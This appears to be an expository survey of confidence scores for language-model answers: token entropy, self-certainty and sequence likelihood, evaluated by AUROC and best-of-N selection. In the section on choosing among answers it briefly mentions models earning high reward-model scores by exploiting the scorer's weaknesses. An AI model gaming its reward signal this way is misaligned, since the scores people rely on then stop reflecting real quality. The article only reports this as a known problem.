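# Token entropy, self-certainty and sequence likelihood as predictors of whether a language model's answer is correct

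## Scoring an answer by the model's own confidence

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A confidence score condenses these probabilities from a whole answer into a single number, in the hope that answers with higher scores are correct more often. Three such scores are mean token entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities were; self-certainty, which measures how far they were from an even spread over the vocabulary; and sequence likelihood, which measures how probable the model made the tokens it wrote. All three are computed without checking the answer against anything outside the model, so whether they predict correctness, and in what sense, is an empirical question.

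### How one question gets many answers

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the basic step with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four candidates. The network gives each candidate a raw score, or logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and add up to one. These values are the next-token distribution, here 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

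A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so the same prompt produces the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" comes next in about a third of runs. Under either rule, the model adds the new token to the prompt and computes a new distribution for the next position. A different draw early on therefore changes the context for every later token, and two responses to the same maths problem can follow different steps and reach different answers.

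Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by it before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. A temperature of 10 flattens the distribution so that all four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Experiments on confidence scores tend to use a moderate temperature. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025), which proposed self-certainty, and *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) both used 0.6.

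Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects correctness. They typically sampled 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures and plotted the success rate. At temperature zero the model always gives the same response, the greedy answer, so the rate is either 0 or 1. At very high temperatures the text degrades towards noise and the rate approaches zero. Between these extremes, nearly every question followed one of two curves. If the greedy answer was right, raising the temperature only lowered the success rate, and if it was wrong, the rate rose to a peak and then fell.

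Repeated sampling is useful for questions with that rising curve. If one response is right with probability P, then K independent responses are all wrong with probability (1 − P)^K. At P = 0.1 and K = 64, this probability is about one in a thousand, so at least one response is almost certainly right, but it is difficult to identify which.

A question is *mixed* for a model that gives both correct and incorrect responses to it. Zhou and colleagues drew 512 responses per question from each of five models on 258 competition-maths and graduate-science questions. Of the 1,290 model-question pairs, 865 were mixed. In the rest, no selection rule could have changed whether the chosen answer was right.

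### Choosing among the answers

Best-of-N selection, the most direct approach, samples N responses, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one. The usual scorer is a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to be higher for better responses. Developers train reward models on human preferences or, for maths and code, on correctness. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) explains that a larger N raises both the expected reward of the selected response and the computation needed for generation.

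Kang and colleagues point out that reward models often need as many parameters as the model they judge, that they become unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and that a model can earn high scores by exploiting their weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that sampling more responses (a larger N) makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the scorer's errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes one distribution of scores for correct responses and another for incorrect ones. Best-of-N keeps only the response with the highest score, so the outcome depends on whether the best-scoring correct response beats the best-scoring incorrect one. A scorer that is sound on average, whether it uses a reward model or confidence, can therefore still select a wrong answer if a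 single incorrect response scores unusually high.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no scorer. It samples several responses and returns the most common final answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time, where voting needs 40 responses to be right 90% of the time. If the model were right only 40% of the time, more votes would make the wrong result more likely. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it is of little use for essays, where no two responses are alike.

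A score from the model's own probabilities is attractive here because the model has already computed the distributions while writing, so scoring takes almost no extra computation. It requires no answer key, second network or matching of answers, none of which is usually available to someone asking a model a real question. The score can also be used to weight votes. In the 60% example, plain voting needed 40 responses to reach 90%, but fewer than ten are enough if each correct response's vote counts double. All of this depends on correct responses tending to score higher. That is open to doubt because a token's probability reflects how predictable the next piece of text is, and predictable text can be false.

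Researchers now use these scores, including self-certainty and negative token entropy, as rewards in reinforcement learning to make a model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

### Testing a score against the truth

Zhou and colleagues show with a small example that the natural test of a score, whether using it in a selection method improves accuracy, can mislead. Suppose that four of five responses give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer. The score is 2 for the right response and 1 for each wrong one, so it ranks them perfectly. But when the scores for each answer are added up, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. It would also win if the scores were shuffled among the responses in any way, so in this example voting accuracy is the same for a perfect score as for a useless one.

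The alternative is to take questions with known answers, label each response correct or incorrect, and compare the labels with the scores. The standard summary is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that incorrect responses tend to score higher than correct ones.

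It matters a great deal which pairs go into the comparison. Zhou and colleagues use two questions with ten responses each. Nine of the ten responses to the easy question are correct, and all ten score 1. One of the ten responses to the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. Put the twenty responses together and there are ten correct and ten incorrect ones, which makes 100 pairs:

| Correct response from | Incorrect response from | Pairs | Outcome | Credit |
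|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Correct one scores higher | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Correct one scores lower | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90 out of 100, or 0.9, but within each question every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Best-of-N with this score would pick a response at random, because the score differs between the two questions but not between responses to the same question.

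Zhou and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Within-question AUROC compares only responses to the same question. They compute it for each mixed question and average the results, weighting each question equally. The cross-question C-index compares whole questions. For each question, they compute the mean score and the share of responses that were correct. Then, across all pairs of questions with different shares, they measure how often the question with the higher share also has the higher mean score. Chance is again 0.5, and the toy score gets a C-index of 1. The C-index is useful for deciding which questions deserve more samples or a stronger model, while choosing among answers to the same question requires the within-question AUROC.

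Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the point in a formula. If λ is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same question, then

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions).

Any score that depends only on the question gets exactly 0.5 in the within-question term, because it ties on every pair. In the toy example λ is 0.18. In real data it tends to be far smaller, because each response can be paired with many more responses to other questions than to its own. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an average of 99.05% of the correct–incorrect pairs came from different questions. If a study samples one response per question, λ is zero and the pooled figure contains no within-question information.

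A high pooled AUROC may come entirely from separating easy questions from hard ones. Bulut rebuilt a published type of predictor that uses a model's internal signals from early in its response. After four tokens, it reached an AUROC of 0.849 when responses to all questions were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, among responses to the same question. A stand-in for question difficulty that ignored the content of the response reached 0.873 on 192,000 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) connects the effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within groups, and adds that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods.

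The gap between the two figures can be small, though. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a trained confidence predictor with a pooled AUROC of 0.742 and a within-question AUROC of 0.726. It also shuffles the correct and incorrect labels among the responses to each question, which preserves the question's difficulty but removes any other signal. The real pooled AUROC was higher than every shuffled one. So responses contain information about correctness beyond question difficulty, but this result doesn't show whether token probabilities capture it.

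Even within-question AUROC predicts best-of-N performance imperfectly, because it averages over all pairs of one correct and one wrong response, while best-of-N uses only the highest-scoring response. For example, if five of ten responses are correct, one wrong response scores highest and the other four wrong ones score lowest, then the correct response scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs. The AUROC is 0.8, but best-of-N returns a wrong answer.

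### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the rate of success. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A user who wants to see an answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right needs calibration. Best-of-N needs only discrimination among responses to the same question, so doubling every score, or adding a constant to all the scores for one question, doesn't change which response wins. Entropy and self-certainty are not probabilities of being correct and would have to be converted before anyone could read them as "80% sure".

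A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. The scores match the success rates exactly, but right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

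They found much the same in practice. Across nine models and four datasets, they compared four ways of getting a confidence score and used each to weight votes. In two, the model states its confidence, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100. In P(True), the model is asked whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes" (in their version, to the token 1). The fourth is sequence likelihood, adjusted for length. The calibration errors below are those left after a standard rescaling of the scores. The saving is how many fewer responses a weighted vote over ten responses used than a plain majority vote needed to reach the same accuracy.

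| Method | Calibration error | Same-question pairs ranked correctly | Saving in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated method saved the least, and sequence likelihood had the worst calibration but came second on ranking. Four methods are too few to establish a rule, but their order by savings matches the within-question column and not the calibration column. The within-question percentages are also low, and even P(True) ranked the wrong response higher in more than a third of pairs.

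*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) also found that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions helped predict whether an answer was correct, even though they were poorly calibrated. On WinoGrande, a hard case, the average AUROC was only 57.9%, but GPT-4 Turbo reached 77.7%. The study compared answers to different questions, so it doesn't show how well these probabilities would choose among several answers to the same question.

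## The three measures and how they can disagree

At each position in a response, the model has a next-token distribution p over a vocabulary of V tokens, where p_j is the probability of token j. −log p_j is close to zero for a token that is almost certain and large for one that is very unlikely. Using natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats and a probability of one in a million gives 13.8 nats. All three measures take a weighted average of −log p_j over the vocabulary at each position and then combine the positions, but they use different weights.

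| Measure | Weight on −log p_j | More confidence means |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 1 for the token the model wrote, 0 for all others | a lower average |
| Token entropy | p_j | a lower average |
| Self-certainty | 1/V for every token | a higher average |

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which studies training rewards that need no answer key, sets out this common form. The direction changes in the last row because probabilities add up to one. If one token takes most of the probability, the thousands of others must be very unlikely, so an average that counts every token equally is large.

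Two distributions over a vocabulary of only four tokens are enough to show how the measures differ:

A = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)

B = (0.60, 0.399998, 0.000001, 0.000001)

In A, one token is nearly certain and the other three are unlikely but possible. In B, two tokens have substantial probability and the rest have almost none.

### Sequence likelihood

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to compute, so software adds logarithms instead:

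total log-probability = log p(y_1) + log p(y_2) + … + log p(y_n),

where y_1 to y_n are the tokens the model wrote. No probability exceeds one, so each extra token lowers the total or at best leaves it unchanged. The total therefore favours short responses. Suppose that a 1,000-token response averages −0.1 per token and a 100-token response averages −0.5. Their totals are −100 and −50, so the short response wins by a factor of e^50, although its tokens were individually much less probable.

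Length normalization divides the total by the number of tokens:

mean log-probability = total log-probability / n

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)

The long response now ranks higher, with a mean log-probability of −0.1 and a perplexity of 1.11, compared with −0.5 and 1.65 for the short one. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at every position. Lower perplexity always means higher mean log-probability, so best-of-N picks the same response with either.

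Dividing by n removes the automatic penalty on length, but the score can still depend on length. If a response becomes more predictable as it goes on, for instance because it repeats itself, the extra tokens raise its mean.

Several papers on confidence rewards confusingly call sequence likelihood "trajectory-level entropy". *PRISM* (2026) uses that name for the total log-probability, while *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the mean. The latter paper added the division by length to an earlier definition. The total and the mean treat short responses differently, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

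### Token entropy, and why likelihood is a noisy version of it

The Shannon entropy of the distribution at one position is

H(p) = −Σ p_j log p_j,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, if all tokens are equally likely. To get a confidence score for a response, one averages H over the positions and puts a minus sign in front.

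If a model samples its next token from the distribution p, the log-probability of that token is a random value whose mean is minus the entropy. Token j is drawn with probability p_j and adds log p_j to the sequence's log-likelihood, so the expected contribution is Σ p_j log p_j = −H(p).

For A, the entropy is 0.168. The log-probability is −0.03 in 97 of 100 draws and −4.61 in the other three, so its standard deviation is 0.78. If all the positions in a 1,000-token response looked like A, the mean log-probability would typically be within about 0.025 of −0.168. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows more generally that when a model generates a long text, the logarithm of the perplexity is, with high probability, close to the average entropy of the distributions along that text. But best-of-N compares responses to the same question, which may have very similar entropies. If two of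 them differ by 0.01, noise of 0.025 can easily reverse their order.

The deviation from entropy does indicate whether the model wrote a likely or an unlikely token. At a position like A, drawing one of the 0.01 tokens lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6 nats. Entropy and self-certainty at that position are the same whichever token is drawn, and the draw affects their later values only if it makes later distributions flatter or sharper. If a mistake begins with an improbable token, likelihood falls at that token.

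All of this assumes that the model samples from the unmodified distribution, which is a temperature of 1. At temperature T it samples from a different distribution q, in which each q_j is proportional to p_j raised to the power 1/T. If the software still records log p_j, the expected value is

Σ q_j log p_j,

which is no longer minus the entropy of p. Below T = 1, sampling favours the likelier tokens, so the expected log-probability is higher than −H(p), and above T = 1 it is lower. At 0.6, the temperature in Kang and colleagues' experiments, it rises from −0.168 to −0.037 for A, but only from −0.673 to −0.648 for B. Under greedy decoding there is no randomness left, and the figures are simply the log-probabilities of the top tokens, −0.030 and −0.511. (If the software records log q_j instead, the expected value is minus the entropy of q.)

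Kang and colleagues also sampled with top-p set to 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability. For distribution A, this leaves one token, so the likelihood is the same on every run, while the entropy of the original distribution still reflects the 3% of probability on the alternatives.

### Self-certainty, and the two directions of one divergence

Self-certainty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

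KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a_j log(a_j / b_j).

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, because the first distribution supplies the weights. Let U be the uniform distribution, which gives every token probability 1/V. The divergence between p and U then has two versions:

KL(p ‖ U) = Σ p_j log(V p_j) = log V − H(p)

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V p_j) = −(1/V) Σ log p_j − log V

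*Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026), which concerns small models that draft text for larger ones, derives the first line. Since log V is constant for a given model, ranking by KL(p ‖ U) gives the same order as ranking by negative entropy. The second line is self-certainty at one position. Entropy and self-certainty thus come from the same divergence taken in opposite directions.

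For a whole response, Kang and colleagues average the second line over all n positions. They note that dropping log V leaves the cross-entropy between U and p and doesn't change any ranking. In their summary of reward formulas, He and colleagues print log V with a plus sign, but their later derivation has the correct minus sign.

Authors also disagree about which direction to call "forward". *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* uses the term for KL(p ‖ U), the entropy version, which *PRISM* and *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) call "reverse". The order of the arguments is therefore a safer guide than the labels. *PRISM* also describes self-certainty as "mode-seeking rather than mode-covering". Those terms come from fitting one distribution to another by minimizing a divergence, whereas a confident response has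 a large divergence from U, and U has no modes to seek or cover.

The two directions also have different ranges. KL(p ‖ U) can't exceed log V, which is 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000, while KL(U ‖ p) grows without bound as any single probability approaches zero. In an example from Kang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct works out the cost of 16 glasses when every second one is discounted. The response with the right answer, $64, has a self-certainty of 17.81, and one with the wrong answer, $12.50, has 17.13. Both scores are high, and selection depends on the fairly small difference between them.

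### Why A and B change places

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.168 | 0.673 |
| KL(p ‖ U) = log 4 − entropy | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Self-certainty, KL(U ‖ p) | 2.08 | 5.88 |

By entropy, A is the more confident distribution. By self-certainty, it is B.

Entropy and self-certainty disagree here because entropy multiplies each −log p_j by p_j, while self-certainty adds the logarithms unweighted. For A, entropy is 0.97 × 0.030 for the top token plus 3 × 0.01 × 4.605 for the others. For B, it is 0.60 × 0.511 plus 0.40 × 0.916, and the two tokens the model will almost never write add only 0.00003. For self-certainty, the sum for B is 0.511 + 0.916 + 13.816 + 13.816 = 29.06, and those same two tokens supply 95% of it. Dividing the sum by four and subtracting log 4 gives 5.88.

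If those two tokens become ten times less likely, each with a probability of one in ten million, entropy falls by only about 0.00002, but self-certainty rises from 5.88 to 7.03. The text the model writes hardly changes, because even before the change it would have written one of those tokens only twice in a million draws.

In a real vocabulary the imbalance is greater. With 100,000 tokens, the twenty most likely ones together get 0.02% of the weight in self-certainty. The top token still has a large but indirect effect. If its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and the others keep their proportions, each of the others becomes 50 times less likely, and self-certainty rises by about log 50, or 3.9 nats. Entropy falls at the same time, so the two measures agree. They can disagree when the probabilities below the top token change relative to one another.

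It's easier to see what self-certainty measures if one writes it in terms of the logits z_j, the raw scores before the softmax:

self-certainty = log Σ exp(z_j) − (average logit) − log V.

When one token dominates, the first term is close to that token's logit, so self-certainty is roughly the gap between that logit and the average logit over the vocabulary, minus a constant.

Whether B should score higher than A depends on what the tokens mean, which none of these formulas includes. If B's two candidates are "so" and "thus", the choice is stylistic, and the high entropy wrongly suggests doubt. If they are the digits 4 and 5 in a final answer, a 40% chance of the other digit is doubt that a confidence score should reflect, and self-certainty largely fails to reflect it.

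Other measures of concentration order A and B the same way as entropy does. Kang and colleagues also considered the sum of squared probabilities, which is 0.94 for A and 0.52 for B, and the exponential of the entropy, which is 1.18 for A and 1.96 for B. The value of 1.96 is consistent with B being close to an even choice between two tokens.

They also tried weighting tokens in self-certainty by how often the model used them in its own answers to training problems, instead of counting every token equally. Tokens that never appeared in those answers got zero weight. Accuracy barely changed on the competition-maths test set and fell on grade-school problems. So, at least on the competition set, the usefulness of self-certainty doesn't seem to come from tokens that don't belong in a maths solution.

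Because self-certainty relies on unlikely tokens, it is also sensitive to how the software stores probabilities. If top-p sampling has already set the excluded tokens to zero, their logarithms are minus infinity and the divergence is infinite. LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty measures, handles this in *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.self_certainty* by removing infinite entries and replacing V with the number of tokens that remain. If the two unlikely tokens in B were set to zero, this rule would leave a nearly even split between two tokens, and the self-certainty would drop from 5.88 to 0.02. The library also reverses the sign, so a higher output means more uncertainty. Two papers could therefore report "self-certainty" for the same responses and get quite different rankings.

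### Using only the most likely tokens

Token confidence, the version of self-certainty in the answer-selection method DeepConf, keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position:

token confidence = −(1/k) Σ log p_j, summed over the top k tokens.

Zhou and colleagues use k = 20, so the software needs only the twenty highest probabilities at each position instead of those for the whole vocabulary. They don't rescale these twenty to add up to one.

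Unlike self-certainty, token confidence isn't a KL divergence and doesn't fall to zero when the model is completely uncertain. If all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely, each has −log p_j = 11.5, so their average, the token confidence, is also 11.5. If twenty tokens share all the probability equally, token confidence is log 20, or 3.0, its lowest possible value. The first distribution is far more uncertain but gets a much higher score. A trained model will rarely produce a completely flat distribution, so this may seldom matter in practice. Still, token confidence is high when the runners-up have low probabilities, either because the top token has most of the probability or because thousands of tokens share it.

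The choice of k can also reverse a ranking. With k = 2, A has the higher token confidence, at 2.32 to B's 0.71. With k = 3, the score includes one of B's excluded tokens, and B leads by 5.08 to 3.08. With k = 20, token confidence depends on how sharply the probabilities fall within the first twenty ranks, while full self-certainty depends mostly on the tokens after them. Truncating entropy in the same way changes it much less, because tokens with tiny probabilities contribute almost nothing to it.

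The logit gap is simpler still. It compares the top token with one competitor further down the list:

logit gap = log p_top − log p_competitor = z_top − z_competitor.

Zhou and colleagues use the twentieth most likely token as the competitor. The competitor's rank matters here too, because the gap between first and second place is 4.57 for A and 0.41 for B, while the gap between first and fourth is 4.57 for A and 13.30 for B.

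Temperature does not change how the logit gap ranks a fixed set of responses, because it divides all logits, and therefore all gaps, by the same number. It can change how entropy ranks them. At a temperature of 2, the entropies of A and B become 0.80 and 0.70, so B is now the more confident distribution. An entropy ranking can therefore depend on whether the software applied the temperature before or after it computed the score.

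Token confidence and the logit gap are also nearly the same measurement. Rearranging the formula gives

token confidence = (average gap between the top token and each of the top k) − log p_top.

The last term is usually tiny. Across Zhou and colleagues' five models and three datasets, it averaged 0.26 for word-like tokens and 0.02 for tokens containing digits, while token confidence averaged 11.7 and 19.5. So token confidence is essentially an average logit gap. When one token dominates, entropy and the log-probability of the top token (another score they tested) are both close to zero and mostly reflect how far that token's probability is below 1. Their four scores therefore form two pairs, and for three of the five models the measured accuracies split into the same pairs.

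### What averaging over the response does

All of the length-normalized scores weight every token in the response equally. A mean log-probability of −0.1 over 100 tokens can come from slight uncertainty at every token, or from 99 tokens with a log-probability of 0 and one with −10. The mean is the same even though the second response may have gone wrong at a single decisive step.

For this reason, reward models that grade a solution step by step often use the lowest grade as the overall score. Kang and colleagues argue that an average can still detect an early mistake, because the model becomes less confident in what follows. They show two solutions to a quadratic equation, one of which begins with an error. Self-certainty is lower for the steps after the error, even though those calculations are themselves correct, while perplexity is about the same in both solutions. This is only one example,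 so it shows how the effect could work but not how common it is.

Averaging also affects entropy and self-certainty differently. Entropy can't fall below zero, so positions where the model is nearly certain all have entropy close to zero, and the average depends mainly on the uncertain positions. Self-certainty keeps rising as the model becomes more certain. If the top token's probability goes from 0.99 to 0.999 and the others keep their proportions, self-certainty in a vocabulary of 100,000 rises by about 2.3 nats, while entropy falls by less than 0.2. A stretch of extremely predictable text can therefore offset a few uncertain tokens more easily in average self-certainty than in average entropy.

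Both measures depend on the type of text. In Zhou and colleagues' data, average entropy was 0.54 for word-like tokens and 0.05 for tokens containing digits. The tokens containing digits also had higher token confidence. A response that is mostly arithmetic can therefore have higher average confidence than one that explains its steps in words, whether or not its answer is right.

### How similar are the two objectives?

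He et al. write that minimizing entropy is "functionally similar" to maximizing the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. They are referring to self-certainty, KL(U ‖ p), for which the algebra only partly supports the claim. Minimizing entropy is equivalent to maximizing the divergence in the other direction, KL(p ‖ U), because that divergence equals a constant minus the entropy.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, token entropy and self-certainty always rank distributions in the same order of confidence, because both depend only on how far the larger probability is above one half. They are also nearly equivalent for distributions close to uniform. They can disagree, as they do for A and B, when there are three or more tokens and the distributions are sharply peaked, which is usual in language models.

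As directions of change, the two objectives are indeed similar. Suppose that one could adjust the logits of B directly to increase each score. The rate at which a score changes with logit z_j is

for self-certainty: p_j − 1/V

for negative entropy: p_j (log p_j + H(p))

For B, the first formula gives (0.35, 0.15, −0.25, −0.25) and the second gives about (0.097, −0.097, 0, 0). Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, and under either objective the first token's logit rises relative to the second's at a rate of about 0.2. Both objectives therefore strengthen the model's preference for the first candidate over the second. Self-certainty also lowers the logits of the two excluded tokens, while entropy leaves them almost unchanged.

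Zhang and colleagues call negative entropy, self-certainty and mean log-probability "partially equivalent" as rewards for reinforcement learning because training on any of them lowers the model's entropy. Their proofs for self-certainty and mean log-probability assume a simplified model in which every context has its own adjustable logits, and the proof for mean log-probability also assumes a particular update rule.

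Measures with similar directions can still favor different responses. Best-of-N compares finished responses, and so does GRPO, the training method that Zhao and colleagues combine with self-certainty. GRPO samples several responses to a question, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely. If one response consisted of positions like A and another of positions like B, a negative-entropy reward would reinforce the first, while a self-certainty reward would reinforce the second.

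He and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in an appendix. They argue in general that confidence rewards sharpen a model's existing preferences, but this argument requires more probable responses to get higher rewards. Self-certainty doesn't guarantee this, they note, because a likely response and a very unlikely one can both have distributions far from uniform. They say self-certainty therefore needs a separate analysis.

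## The first comparison: choosing among 64 answers

Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty in February 2025 as a way to choose among many responses to the same question. They used several measures to choose from the same sets of responses and counted how often each measure led to a correct choice. Self-certainty did best, and its lead was largest when there were many responses to choose from. But it did much worse than majority voting on questions with short final answers, so they also used it to weight votes, which worked slightly better than plain voting.

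### How the test worked

Kang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on LiveBench-Math. These maths problems were released after the model, so their answers were unlikely to be in its training data. The model wrote 64 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers took the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses and kept the highest-scoring one in each subset. They repeated the experiment five times and averaged the accuracies.

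The five measures were perplexity, self-certainty, negative entropy, the sum of squared probabilities (called Gini) and the negative exponential of the entropy (called distributional perplexity). Distributional perplexity ranks distributions at a single position exactly as negative entropy does, but the two measures can rank responses differently once they are averaged over positions. For example, a response with entropies of 0 and 2 at its two positions has the same average entropy as a response with entropies of 1 and 1. The average exponentials are 4.2 and 2.7, so the first response, which has one very uncertain position, scores worse on distributional perplexity.

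Some responses had no answer that a program could extract, mostly because the model hadn't followed the formatting instructions. Kang and colleagues excluded these and used the first remaining response as a baseline, which is equivalent to choosing a usable response at random. Greedy decoding is a weaker baseline because it produces only one response. On LiveBench-Math, the greedy answer was right 12.2% of the time and the first usable answer 17.7%. Part of any improvement over greedy decoding there probably comes from discarding unusable responses, which doesn't depend on confidence.

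### Only self-certainty kept improving

On LiveBench-Math, self-certainty's accuracy kept rising at 32 and 64 responses, while that of the other measures levelled off or fell after 16. Perplexity did reasonably well with few responses, but with 16 or more, all four other measures beat it.

Kang and colleagues also compared perplexity and self-certainty on three more benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and CRUXEval-O, in which the model predicts the output of a short Python program. The table gives the percentage of questions where the chosen response was correct. The largest N is 32 for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the rest.

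| Benchmark | First answer | Perplexity, N = 8 | Perplexity, largest N | Self-certainty, N = 8 | Self-certainty, largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| MATH | 49.1 | 53.3 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| CRUXEval-O | 42.9 | 44.7 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 45.8 |

With eight responses, self-certainty leads by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. With more responses, the lead grows to 3.7 points on LiveBench-Math and 4.7 on MATH, and perplexity gets worse on both. On the other two benchmarks, perplexity improves slightly and the lead stays near one point or less. So the choice of measure matters most for hard maths problems with many responses.

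More responses can lower accuracy because a larger sample is more likely to include a bad response with an unusually high score, and perplexity does give very good scores to some bad responses. Kang and colleagues plotted the scores of all responses to MATH problems at difficulty level 4 out of 5. For self-certainty, correct and incorrect responses had different centres, with the correct ones higher. Perplexity did not clearly separate the two groups, and it favoured responses that had no answer at all. (The plot combines responses to many questions, so part of the separation for self-certainty may reflect how easy the questions were.)

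Many of the responses without an answer repeated themselves, stopped early or went on far too long. Repetition makes the next token easy to predict, which lowers perplexity. These responses also had low self-certainty. It isn't obvious why, since one would expect repetition to sharpen the whole distribution and raise self-certainty.

The best-of-N test excluded these responses, so they can't directly explain why selection by perplexity got worse as N grew. Responses that ramble or repeat themselves but still end with an answer might explain it, although the experiments didn't isolate them. The exclusion also made perplexity look better than it would for a user who picked the lowest-perplexity response without checking that it contained an answer.

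### Longer responses scored higher on the other measures

Kang and colleagues suggest that length explains the difference. They plotted the score of each LiveBench-Math response against its number of characters. Longer responses tended to score higher on every measure except self-certainty, which showed little relation to length. They conclude that a model could not raise its self-certainty simply by writing more. They also cite earlier work in which perplexity fell as the text grew longer when top-p was low.

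The explanation is plausible, but the plot is fairly weak evidence for it. The plot combines responses to different questions, while best-of-N compares responses to the same question. It also doesn't show whether the longer responses were wrong more often. If they weren't, favouring them wouldn't reduce accuracy. Later work on other models examined the effect of length more closely.

Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using self-certainty. They prove that when a small training step raises the probability of a target token, it also raises self-certainty at that position if the token's probability was already greater than the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. In distribution B from the previous section, that sum is 0.52, so training towards the token with probability 0.60 would raise self-certainty, while training towards the one with 0.40 would at first lower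 it. The most likely token nearly always meets the condition, so ordinary training tends to raise self-certainty on text that the model already predicts well. But this applies to true and false training text alike, so it gives little reason to expect correct answers to new questions to score higher.

### Majority voting did better

On MATH, the first usable answer was right 49.1% of the time. Choosing the one of 64 responses with the highest self-certainty raised accuracy to 56.7%, but majority voting over the same responses reached 63.4%.

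Voting over only eight responses also reached 58.6% on MATH, more than self-certainty reached with 64. On the other three benchmarks too, voting over eight responses beat self-certainty over 32 or 64. If a program can compare the final answers, sampling eight responses and counting votes therefore takes less compute and is more accurate than sampling 64 and choosing the most confident one.

Unlike self-certainty, voting takes into account how often separate attempts reach the same answer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a spuriously high score can distort best-of-N. Both methods did far worse than an oracle that picks a correct response whenever the sample contains one.

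They also tested two reward models on GSM8K and CRUXEval-O. One has seven billion parameters and grades each step of a maths solution. With 64 responses, it reached 95.2% on GSM8K, compared with 91.0% for voting and 88.9% for self-certainty. On CRUXEval-O it reached 48.6%, between self-certainty's 45.8% and voting's 50.4%. The other has three billion parameters and grades whole responses. It did slightly better than self-certainty on GSM8K, at 89.9%, but on CRUXEval-O its accuracy fell from 42.0% with eight responses to 39.6% with 64. Taking the first usable answer gave 42.9%. Self-certainty was much less accurate than a strong maths reward model on maths, but it never did worse than the baseline.

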